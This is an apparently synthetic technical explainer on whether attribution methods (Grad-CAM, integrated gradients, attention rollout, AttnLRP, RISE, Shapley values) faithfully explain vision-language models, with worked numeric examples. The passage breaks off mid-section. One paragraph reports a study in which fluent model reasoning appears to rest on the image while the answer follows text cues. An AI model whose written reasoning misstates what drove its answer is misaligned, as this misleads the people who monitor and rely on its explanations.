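# How faithful are attribution methods for vision-language models?

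## Vision-language models and what a faithful explanation is

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input. Some VLMs score how well the two match, while others write new text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. People use them to search photo collections, read charts and documents, and interpret medical scans.

An attribution method, such as the well-known Grad-CAM, tries to explain one of these outputs by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. Researchers usually show the scores as a heat map over the image, and they can shade the words of the question in the same way. The map is faithful only if its scores reflect what the model used to reach its output, and a map can look tidy without being faithful.

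### Two kinds of model

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, the standard example of a dual encoder. A dual encoder contains two separate networks. One turns the image into a list of numbers (a vector), the other turns the text into a vector of the same length, and the output is the similarity between the two. CLIP scales both vectors to length one and computes

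score(image, text) = e^t × (u · v)

where u is the image vector, v is the text vector, and t is a number learned in training. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each training step the model saw N pairs, and training pushed the scores of the N true pairings up and those of the N² − N false pairings down. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each candidate label and takes the caption with the highest score.

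The image encoder in a dual encoder has no access to the text, so the image vector is the same whatever the caption. Generative VLMs process the image and text together. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared both families with people on 960 visual questions. The dual encoders' mistakes overlapped most with those of people who saw the image for 80 milliseconds, though the overlap was not much greater than accuracy alone would predict. On average, the generative models' mistakes overlapped most with those of people who could look as long as they liked.

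LLaVA, from Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, shows the basic design of a generative VLM. A vision encoder (LLaVA borrows CLIP's) cuts the image into a grid of small square patches and produces a vector for each. A learned matrix converts these vectors to the size that the language model uses for words. The results are image tokens, and the language model receives them in one sequence with the tokens of the question, which are words or pieces of words. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For an image I, a question q and an answer y of n tokens,

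p(y | I, q) = p(y₁ | I, q) × p(y₂ | I, q, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | I, q, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every token the model generates becomes input for the next one. An image patch can therefore affect the last word of an answer either directly or through earlier tokens.

Newer models keep this plan but complicate it in ways that affect attribution. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one image token, so a score for one token covers four cells of the encoder's grid. The model also adds features from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder to the first three layers of the language model. Image information therefore enters the language model at four places, and a method that examines only the first misses what enters at the other three. Some versions also write out long reasoning before they answer.

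### Layers, attention, logits and gradients

Attribution methods use a few quantities inside the model. Both kinds of VLM usually process tokens in a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector. Within a layer, attention is the step that moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes weights over the tokens available to it and mixes in their information in proportion to those weights.

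After several layers, the vector at a patch's position no longer describes that patch alone. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, note that the image tokens covering an object can carry information from outside it. Tokens outside an object can also carry information about it. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, measured the causal effect of individual image tokens and found that those with strong effects often lay outside the region of interest. A heat map that shows each token's score on that token's patch can therefore look wrong even when the scores are right about the tokens.

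Logits are the raw scores that a model produces before it converts them to probabilities. CLIP's scaled similarities are logits. A generative model computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary, then exponentiates them and divides each result by their sum. If "yes" has a logit of 4, "no" has 2 and everything else is negligible, "yes" gets a probability of about 0.88. Many attribution methods try to explain where one such number came from.

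A gradient is the rate at which an output changes for a tiny change in each input number. Gradients are attractive because they take little computation, as Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. One pass forward through the network and one pass back give the gradient for every input, whereas changing the inputs one by one takes at least one run per input. The saving is large in one of the models that Du and colleagues studied, where the main view of a photograph becomes 576 image tokens. However, a gradient describes the slope at the actual input, and the effect of removing a patch altogether may be quite different.

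### Faithful and plausible

Zhang and colleagues define attribution as a function that scores chosen aspects of a model for a given output. These aspects may be input features, training examples or internal components. An attribution map scores input features, which here are image patches, text tokens or both.

Such scores are correct if they are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, two qualities that researchers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They were writing about language models, but the distinction also applies to images.

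Suppose a photograph shows a tennis player, the question is "Is there a tennis racket?", and the model answers "yes". An attribution map highlights the racket, which looks like a sensible explanation. Now suppose the model would have answered "yes" to that wording with any photograph, or with none, because questions of this form in its training data mostly had that answer. Then the racket's pixels had no effect on the answer, so the map is unfaithful even though it is plausible.

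Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) use the same question in a related experiment in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*. They used the box that human annotators had drawn around the correct region as their map, and masked the highest-ranked patches first. The model's confidence barely moved. They treat the human box as a perfect explanation and conclude that the masking test is at fault, since the text alone could keep the confidence up. Their complaint about the test is fair, but their premise looks doubtful to anyone who accepts Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, because the box only shows where the racket is, and whether the model used that region is still in dispute.

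Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement at all. They say people cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. Correct answers are no guide either, since an explanation should work just as well for the model's mistakes. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking maps would coincide with correct outputs, but the maps would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

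They also doubt that any explanation is always faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will fail to match it on some inputs. For them, the practical question is how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

A map can't be checked directly against their definition because nobody has a list of what the model actually used. Researchers usually test the map by experiment instead. If it ranks a patch highly, erasing that patch should change the output. This works poorly when the image and the text are each enough to give the answer, a situation called cross-modal redundancy. If one is erased, the other still supports the answer, so the output may not change even if the model used both.

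### Language priors

VLMs often answer from the wording of a question, as in the racket example. This tendency to answer from text and general knowledge instead of the image is called a language prior. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) traces the finding back to 2017, when Goyal and colleagues showed that models trained on an early question-answering dataset could often answer correctly from the question alone.

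Estimates of how strong this tendency is today vary. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of the time the questions from six benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of the accuracy they had with images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading VLM they tested and outperformed radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

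Singla and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They tested six smaller open models on questions about 540 images. On the original benchmark questions, the models scored 40 to 69 percent with the image and 5 to 9 percent without it.

Part of the disagreement may arise because Asadi and colleagues divide accuracy without images by accuracy with them, but do not first subtract the accuracy expected from random guessing. The models and questions also differ, and Singla's set has nothing comparable to the medical benchmarks, where images mattered least. The strength of a language prior seems to depend on the model and the questions, so anyone testing attribution maps has to measure it for the model and questions they use.

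A correct answer without the image shows only that the text was enough; the model might still have used the image when it was present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats the comparison of answers with and without the image as a proxy for whether the image contributed, since the output alone does not show this.

Separate maps for image and text do not show whether a model combined the two. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a model that predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a clinical note. One map highlights cloudy areas of the lung and the other highlights the word "cough". A doctor would find both sensible, but the maps would look the same whether the model combined the two signs or ignored the X-ray because it had learned that "cough" usually goes with pneumonia.

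### What a method changes and what it explains

Explanation methods differ in what the researcher changes. Some change nothing and read attention weights or gradients from an ordinary run. Some change the input, for instance by covering part of the image. Others change the model's internal state, as activation patching does by copying vectors from one run into another. An explanation is causal if it is based on changing the input or the internal state and measuring the effect.

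Du and colleagues recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, fed the altered version to only some of the points where image information enters the language model, and asked about the colour. In two sizes of Qwen3-VL, using the altered version at the first entry point changed 65 to 74 percent of the answers, and using it at the later ones changed none. In the older model DeepStack-L-Vicuna-7B, the figures were 5 percent for the first and 63 percent for the later ones. This internal change revealed a difference between entry points that no heat map over the photograph could show, because both versions of the object occupy the same patches.

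Explanations also differ in what they explain, which may be one output, such as the word "yes", or a whole generated response. The two choices are independent:

| What changes | Explaining one output | Explaining a whole response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Reading the attention weights behind "yes" | Following attention from word to word through the response |
| The input | Covering the racket and measuring the change in "yes" | Covering the racket and measuring the change in the probability of the full response |
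| The internal state | Swapping the racket's image tokens and measuring the change in "yes" | Swapping the same tokens and measuring the change in every later word |

A static attribution is one map for one output, and it doesn't show the steps between input and output. A static map can also be a causal explanation, though writers sometimes treat the two as mutually exclusive. Occlusion, for example, covers one part of the image at a time with a grey square and records how much the prediction changes. This produces a single static map in which every score comes from an intervention.

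Dynamic attribution follows influence through the successive tokens that a model generates, and it need not be causal. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds up the routes by which an input token could influence the response through earlier generated tokens, and it computes these routes from internal signals without intervening on the model. It does intervene at a later step, when it masks the whole image or the whole prompt to set the balance between image scores and text scores, so one method can belong in two rows of the table. A single map for an entire response is still static if it leaves out which generated words carried the influence.

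Dynamic attribution would help most with long responses, but it also takes the most computation there. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) notes that models now write thousands of reasoning tokens, too many for existing methods to produce a map for each while a user waits. Reading the model's written reasoning instead can mislead, because it too can be plausible but unfaithful. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of 18 VLMs, found that fluent reasoning can appear to rest on the image while the answer follows cues in the text.

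### Why most tests use open-weight models

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, and reading or replacing an internal state requires access to the running network. Companies that sell access to a closed model through an online interface offer neither. *UNBOX* (2026) makes this point about methods for explaining vision models in general. For the same reason, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) had to use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, for its comparison with attention and gradient methods.

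Providers of closed models may withhold even the probabilities of output tokens. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quoted an error that requests for these probabilities can return, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Without them, an outsider can still cover part of an image and ask again, but can see only whether the answer changes, not shifts in confidence too small to change it.

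Some tests need only the model's answers. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) compares a model's answer when given both inputs with its answers when given each one alone. If only one input reproduces the joint answer, the rule attributes the answer to that input. If each input does, either was enough, and if neither does, the answer needed both. This rule works on any model that returns text, but it doesn't identify which patch or word mattered.

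The detailed evidence therefore comes mostly from fairly small open models. Ky and colleagues tested versions of LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and Yuan and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL for their main results. Outside researchers mostly cannot check whether attribution methods are equally faithful for the largest closed models.

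## How attribution methods compute their scores

Attribution methods compute their scores from a model's gradients, from its attention weights, by distributing the output score backwards through the layers, or by covering parts of the input and running the model again. Most were developed before today's VLMs, for networks that assign one label to an image or a sentence. Each method relies on an assumption about the network to simplify the calculation, and its scores can be unfaithful where that assumption fails.

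### Input times gradient and integrated gradients

The earliest gradient methods, as Sarpong and Commey recount in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), used the gradient itself as the score. Input times gradient is a small refinement:

score of input i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here f is the output to explain and xᵢ is one input value, such as the brightness of a pixel. If f = 3x₁ + 2x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, the scores are 3 and 8, which add up to the output of 11. The method is exact in this case because the function is linear. In general, it assumes that the slope at the actual input stays the same down to zero.

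*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simple example in which input times gradient fails. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so input times gradient gives x a score of zero, even though x is the only input and setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A VLM's output could flatten in the same way if half of a tennis racket were already enough to make it certain of its answer.

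They proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The user picks a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, usually a black image, and computes the gradient at many points on the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

In the flat example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores of all the inputs always add up to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline.

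Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5 percent of the exact sum, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advised users to check the sum and add points if it was off. Ky and colleagues used only five points when they benchmarked the method on VLMs, so they tested a much coarser version than its inventors recommended.

The choice of baseline can change the scores substantially. With a black baseline, any pixel that is already black has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets a score of zero, even if the model recognised a hockey puck by its blackness. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the baseline's effect with the function f = x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1). Each input gets ½ with a baseline of (0, 0), but if the baseline is (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. Both sets of scores are correct relative to their own baseline. The straight line from the baseline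 to the input can also pass through dim images unlike anything in the training data, where the model's gradients may mean little.

The inventors also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers then found counterexamples to this claim, and proves four corrected versions for a restricted class of methods. These results do not determine which baseline a user should choose.

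### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, who designed it for convolutional networks, the standard image models of the time. A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids called channels. Each channel responds to some visual pattern, and each cell of its grid corresponds to a region of the image. Grad-CAM works on the last such layer, where the patterns are the most abstract but the network still keeps track of location. It has three steps:

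1. For each channel k, compute the gradient of the output with respect to every cell and take the mean. Call this weight αₖ.
2. Multiply each channel by its weight and add up the results, cell by cell.
3. Replace negative values with zero.

As a formula, with Aₖ for the grid of channel k,

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

A two-by-two grid is enough to show what the last step removes. Suppose the model answers "tennis", channel one responds to rackets, and channel two responds to shuttlecocks, which suggest badminton. A semicolon separates the rows of each grid:

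- Channel one is [4, 0; 0, 0], with a mean gradient of 0.5.
- Channel two is [0, 2; 2, 0], with a mean gradient of −0.25.
- The weighted sum is [2, −0.5; −0.5, 0].
- The final map is [2, 0; 0, 0].

Only the racket's cell remains on the map. The two cells with shuttlecocks lowered the score for "tennis", but they now look the same as the bottom right cell, which had nothing in it. A reader therefore can't tell that the photograph contained evidence against the answer.

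Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values to show only what supported the class. They also reported that maps without this step were worse at locating the object. Better localization makes a map more plausible, but the map can still omit part of what affected the score.

Averaging the gradients causes a different problem. Channel one's mean gradient of 0.5 could come from a gradient of 0.5 in every cell, or from a gradient of 2 in the top right cell and 0 in the other three. In the second case, a small change to the racket's cell would not affect the output, but Grad-CAM would still give the cell a score of 2. Sarpong and Commey list this as a known failure and describe a variant called HiResCAM that avoids it by multiplying each cell's activation by that cell's own gradient.

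Averaging the gradients is harmless if the network itself averages each channel over the whole image and then applies a linear classifier, because each channel's gradient is then the same in every cell. Class activation mapping, the method that Grad-CAM generalises, was limited to such networks. Grad-CAM was appealing because it worked on many others without retraining, but in those networks a channel's gradient may differ between cells.

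### Attention weights and attention rollout

Attention weights are a more obvious source of scores in transformers, the networks behind most current VLMs. At the position where the model produces its answer, the last layer has an attention weight for every token it can draw on, and a researcher can display these weights on the image patches. Reading this raw attention map as an attribution assumes that a token with a large weight had a large influence. It also assumes that the token's vector still describes its own patch, although by the last layer every token's vector mixes in information from other tokens.

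Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested how closely attention weights match each word's effect on a small text model's predictions. They trained the six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out each word in turn and recorded the change in the correct answer's probability. The rank correlation between the attention weights and these changes was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third, and 0.29 in the last.

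They proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Each layer of a transformer adds the result of attention to the token's existing vector, so Abnar and Zuidema count half of the new vector as coming from the token itself and half from attention. They average the attention weights over the layer's heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights, and then multiply the layers together:

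Âₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I

R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

Aₗ is the table of averaged weights in layer l, I is the identity matrix (each token passes only to itself), and L is the number of layers. A row of R gives the share of one final token that comes from each input token.

In each layer of a two-layer model, for example, an answer position might attend to one patch with weight 0.6 and to itself with weight 0.4, while the patch attends only to itself. Halving these weights and adding 0.5 to each position's weight on itself gives the answer position weights of 0.3 on the patch and 0.7 on itself. The patch's total share is then 0.3 from the second layer plus 0.7 × 0.3 carried over from the first, or 0.51.

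With rollout, the correlation in the last layer of the verb model rose to 0.71. The gain was much smaller in a pretrained sentiment model, where Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients instead. Raw attention had a correlation of 0.09 there, and rollout had 0.13.

Rollout assumes that information mixes between tokens in fixed proportions. It leaves out the part of each layer that processes tokens one by one, and its equal weighting of attention and the residual connection is a convention rather than a measured value. A token could place half its attention on a patch that contributes very little, or whose contribution later layers discard. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

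Rollout also cannot explain why a model chose one answer rather than another. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates each token's contribution regardless of which class has the highest score. In a VLM, the scores for "yes" and "no" at the answer position are computed using the same attention weights, so rollout produces the same map for both.

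Generative models create a further difficulty because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warned that this would bias rollout towards the start of the input. *AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to a generative model and instead reports large artefacts at the last two image patches, which it suggests have the same cause. In either case, some of the pattern reflects the tokens' order rather than their content.

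### Gradient-weighted attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combined attention with gradients so that the map would depend on the answer. They multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight. Then they set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

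Ā = mean over heads of max(0, ∇A × A)

∇A is the table of gradients, and the multiplication is entry by entry. A running table R starts as the identity matrix, and at each layer the method adds the new influence to it:

R ← R + ĀR

Models such as VisualBERT, which Chefer and colleagues used, put image and text tokens in one sequence, so a single row of R contains a score for every patch and every word. The method applies fairly directly to LLaVA-style VLMs because they have the same layout. Chefer and colleagues also gave rules for models that keep image and text in separate streams with attention between them.

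The method multiplies each head's weight on a patch by that weight's gradient, so a large weight adds nothing to the patch's score if the output doesn't respond to it. But the method sets negative products to zero before it averages across heads, and this can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose one head has a weight of 0.8 on a patch and a gradient of −0.5, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a gradient of 2. The products are −0.4 and 0.2, with a mean of −0.1, so on balance the patch counts against the answer. With the negative product set to zero, the mean is 0.1, and the map shows the patch as supporting the answer.

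The running table is also still based on the assumption that layers are linked through attention alone. The gradient, however, accounts for everything after a given attention weight, including the steps that process tokens individually.

### Relevance propagation and AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backwards, one layer at a time, to the input. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to measure how much each pixel contributes to an image classifier's prediction, as *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) recounts. Its central rule, conservation, requires the scores in every layer to add up to the same total.

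In the basic version, a unit passes its score to its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit has a score of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The scores become unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1, and the inputs receive 240 and −232. These still add up to 8, but a tiny change in either contribution would change them greatly. Practical versions add a small number to the sum before dividing by it, which keeps the scores smaller and more stable.

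A transformer has steps that this rule does not cover, such as the multiplication of attention weights by token vectors. Early versions of LRP for transformers did not pass relevance through the steps that process tokens one by one, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, supplies rules for the whole network. Ky and colleagues describe the ones they used:

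- Where the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, each gets an equal share of the credit.
- Where it rescales a vector to a standard size, the method treats the scaling factor as a constant.
- Where it applies a non-linear function to a single number, the score passes through unchanged.

Software can carry out these rules in one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the result as the input times a modified gradient, in which the rules replace the true derivatives at certain steps.

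Using AttnLRP therefore means assuming that its rules divide credit in the way the network uses information. The rules are reasonable conventions, but researchers chose them and did not derive them by changing something and measuring the effect on the output. Conservation does not show that the division is right, because countless different sets of scores add up to an output of 10.

Sundararajan and colleagues objected to LRP on similar grounds. They described two small networks that always give the same output but receive different LRP scores. One computes max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂) and the other computes max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂). Both then replace a negative result with zero. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, each outputs 1. If the rule shares scores among the variable inputs only, the scores are 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. If the constant −1 keeps its own share,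 both networks give 3 and −1. This dependence on the rule may be why Sarpong and Commey are less critical. They say LRP gives equivalent networks the same scores under standard rules in certain architectures, but that custom rules can break this. A user of AttnLRP has to know which rules the software applies, because the scores depend on them.

### Patch-text similarity maps for CLIP

CLIP allows a shortcut, because its output is already a similarity between an image vector and a text vector. A researcher can compare the text vector with each patch separately:

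score of patch i = pᵢ · v

where v is the caption's vector and pᵢ is the vector at patch i in the image encoder's last layer, converted to the same size. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, treat this as class activation mapping with the text vector in place of a classifier's weights. It needs no gradients, and the same patch vectors serve for any number of captions.

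A similarity map assumes that the patch vectors match what went into the image vector. In the transformer versions of CLIP, the image vector comes from a separate summary token, which gathers information from the patches through attention. CLIP doesn't use the patch vectors that the last layer outputs, so changing them would not change its score. A similarity map computed from these vectors can therefore be faithful only if they happen to resemble what the summary token gathered.

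These maps also tend to highlight a dog when the caption says "cat". Bilgiç and colleagues explain this with geometry. They computed the similarity between the text vectors of every pair of the 1,000 labels in ImageNet, a standard image collection. The average was 0.59 on a scale where 0 means unrelated, and no pair was below 0.09. If the vectors for "cat" and "dog" have a similarity of 0.6, then

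map for "cat" = 0.6 × map for "dog" + a remainder

In a photograph of a dog, the "cat" map contains a fainter copy of the "dog" map. Scaling each map to the full colour range can make the copy look as strong as the original. The equation is exact for similarity maps but only approximate for methods that set negative values to zero, such as gradient-weighted attention.

Bilgiç and colleagues call such a map a hallucinated explanation, and they remove the shared part of the text vector before computing it. It is less clear whether the original map is unfaithful. The same equation applies to CLIP's own output, so a photograph of a dog gets part of its score for "cat" from the direction that the two words share. If the dog's patches do raise the score for "cat", a map that highlights them is faithful to the model. Removing the shared part gives a map of what supports "cat" beyond what the two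 words share. This map is often more useful, but it explains a different score from the one CLIP produced.

### Occlusion and RISE

Masking methods measure the effect of removing something instead of estimating it. Zeiler and Fergus introduced the simplest of them, occlusion with a grey square, for convolutional networks:

score of patch i = f(image) − f(image with patch i covered)

Occlusion calculates the change in the model's output exactly, but covering a region with a grey square only approximates removing it. The square becomes part of the input and may resemble an object or otherwise disrupt the output. Occlusion also covers only one region at a time, so it misses information that appears in two places.

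Petsiuk, Das and Saenko's *RISE* (2018) covers many regions at once. The method generates random masks, runs the model on each masked image, and gives each pixel the average output over the masks that left it visible. For N masks, with mₙ(i) = 1 if mask n keeps pixel i and 0 if it hides it,

score of pixel i = (1 / Np) × Σₙ f(image under mask n) × mₙ(i)

where p is the chance that a mask keeps a given pixel. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), RISE draws each mask on a coarse grid, enlarges it to the size of the image and shifts it slightly at random. The masks therefore have soft edges, with values between 0 and 1.

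Suppose an image has three patches. The model is fully confident in "yes" if either of the first two is visible, and its confidence is 0 if both are hidden. The third patch has no effect. Occlusion gives all three a score of 0, because covering any one of them leaves the confidence unchanged. If RISE keeps each patch half of the time, the first two get a score of 1. The third gets 0.75, because at least one of the first two is visible in three quarters of the masks that keep it.

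RISE finds the useful patches here, but it gives an irrelevant patch a score of 0.75 because its scores have no natural zero. Only the differences between scores are informative. With a limited number of masks, chance can also give different scores to patches that matter equally. The result also depends on the size of the masked regions, because the map can't show detail finer than the coarse grid.

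### What one map costs

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. The table lists how many passes through the model each method takes and whether it can give different maps for different possible answers to the same question.

| Method | Passes for one map | Map depends on the answer explained? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw attention | One forward | No |
| Attention rollout | One forward | No |
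| Patch-text similarity | One forward through each encoder | Yes, through the caption |
| Input times gradient | One forward, one backward | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | One forward, part of one backward | Yes |
| Gradient-weighted attention | One forward, one backward | Yes |
| AttnLRP | One forward, one modified backward | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward | Yes |
| Occlusion | One forward for each position, plus one | Yes |
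| RISE | One forward for each random mask | Yes |

Covering each of 576 patches in turn takes 577 forward passes. *AtMan* estimates that LIME and SHAP, which also test combinations of masked parts, can need several hundred thousand. Besides forward passes, attention methods need the full table of attention weights from every layer, which fast implementations avoid storing. Ky and colleagues had to rewrite part of Qwen2.5-VL's code to keep these tables, and found that the attention methods took considerable time to run.

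### Choosing an output to explain

A classifier has one score per label, and every method above starts from one of these scores. A generative VLM instead produces a new set of logits for every token it writes. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that Grad-CAM could start from any number that a network computes, including the score of a word in a caption or of an answer to a question, but the person applying the method still has to choose which number to use.

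Ky and colleagues let the model answer freely, searched the response for the token that gave the answer, such as "Yes" or "B", and explained that token alone. This works for short answers to closed questions. For an answer of several tokens, one can explain the probability of the whole sequence, but the attribution map may mostly reflect an unimportant word that the model was unsure about.

Explaining a logit is also different from explaining a probability. In the earlier case, "yes" has a logit of 4 and "no" has 2. If a patch adds 1 to both logits, it gets credit in a map for the "yes" logit but not in a map for the probability, which is 0.88 with or without the patch. Someone who wants to know why the model answered "yes" and not "no" should explain either the probability or the difference between the two logits.

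In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compared three targets for attribution in text-only language models: the logit of one token, the overall shape of the probability distribution, and the model's confidence. Each takes one backward pass. They argue that in translation, where many next words may be acceptable, a single token is an arbitrary target and the whole distribution is a better one. Many next words may also be acceptable in an image caption, but the experiments did not include images.

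If a VLM writes "The player holds a racket", an attribution map for "racket" can give credit to the earlier words "The player holds", but it doesn't show which image patches led the model to write them. Researchers designed newer methods such as Token Activation Map, GLIMPSE and VTRACE for generated text.

### Putting image and text on one scale

Some methods score image patches and words together. Gradient-weighted attention gives both sets of scores in one row, and the scores from integrated gradients add up to one total across the image and the question. Scoring them together doesn't make the balance between them meaningful. Ky and colleagues used a black image as the image baseline and padding tokens, which fill empty space, as the text baseline. If the black image is further from a normal input than the padding is, the image may get more of the total for that reason alone.

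Each token is a long vector, so a method must combine the scores of the vector's individual numbers into one score for the token. Adding the scores keeps their signs, so large positive and negative scores can cancel. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues instead take the length of the gradient vector, which avoids cancellation but doesn't show whether the token raised or lowered the output.

There are usually far more image patches than words. Suppose 576 patches score 0.001 each and the eight words of a question score 0.05 each. Each word scores 50 times as high as each patch, yet the patches total 0.576 and the words only 0.4. Whether the model appears to have relied more on the image therefore depends on whether one compares individual tokens or totals. Researchers who rescale the two maps separately, so that each has the same brightest colour, can no longer make either comparison from the maps.

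Ky and colleagues' benchmark avoids the issue by ranking patches only against patches and words only against words. It can show whether a method found the right patches and words, but not whether it divided credit correctly between the image and the text. The masking step in Yuan and colleagues' method at least bases that division on a measured effect.

### Mapping scores back to places in the image

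In a convolutional network, each cell of Grad-CAM's grid corresponds to a known region of the image, so enlarging the grid gives a reasonable heat map. In a VLM, the image tokens have already exchanged information inside the vision encoder, so a token's score may reflect the content of patches other than its own.

One response to token mixing is to compute attributions at an early layer of the language model, before the tokens mix further. LLaVA-CAM, a version of Grad-CAM for VLMs, takes its gradients from an early layer because information becomes diluted in the deepest ones. Ky and colleagues followed this advice and used layer 7 for both LLaVA-CAM and ordinary Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues had found the reverse in convolutional networks, where maps from shallower layers distinguished classes less well. The two findings are compatible because layer 7 of the language model comes after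 the entire vision encoder. For the same reason, using an early layer of the language model doesn't undo the mixing that has already happened in the vision encoder.

Another response is to continue back through the vision encoder to the pixels, as input times gradient and integrated gradients can. The scores then correspond to specific locations in the image, but the extra layers add noise. In one of Ky and colleagues' examples, these maps traced the edges of cabinets and tables for a question about how many light switches a room contained. AttnLRP's inventors recommend a special rule for vision layers to reduce such noise, but the computation returned invalid numbers when Ky and colleagues used it. They left the rule out, so their AttnLRP results apply only to a version without it.

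Masking part of the photograph itself avoids the mapping problem because the researcher chooses the region before the model runs. If a racket's patch passes its information to a token over the grass, and the language model uses it there, covering the racket changes the answer, so masking attributes the answer to the racket. Grad-CAM inside the language model would highlight the grass. Both results can be correct, because masking identifies the part of the image that mattered and Grad-CAM identifies the token that carried the information.

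## What one score per feature can and cannot express

A model's answer may depend on how an image patch and a word combine, but an attribution map only gives each a separate score. Game theory exactly defines both individual and combined effects, so one can calculate what the map leaves out.

### Shapley values and the Harsanyi dividend

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In attribution, the players are the patches and words. The payoff v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are visible and a neutral baseline replaces the rest. With n features, the Shapley value of feature j is

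φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain j. An equivalent procedure is to hide everything, reveal the features one at a time in random order, and record how much the output changes when j appears. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders.

*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) lists the properties that make the rule attractive. The scores add up to the whole change in output, features that contribute equally get equal scores, and a feature that contributes nothing gets zero. When several payoffs are added together, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the separate payoffs, so researchers can average scores over many examples.

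With just one patch p and one word t, there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

φₚ = ½ [v(p) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(pt) − v(t)]

where v(pt) is the output with both visible and v(∅) the output with both hidden. The Harsanyi dividend measures what the pair adds beyond the two separate effects:

dividend = v(pt) − v(p) − v(t) + v(∅)

Consider three toy models that all output 0 when both inputs are hidden and 1 when both are visible:

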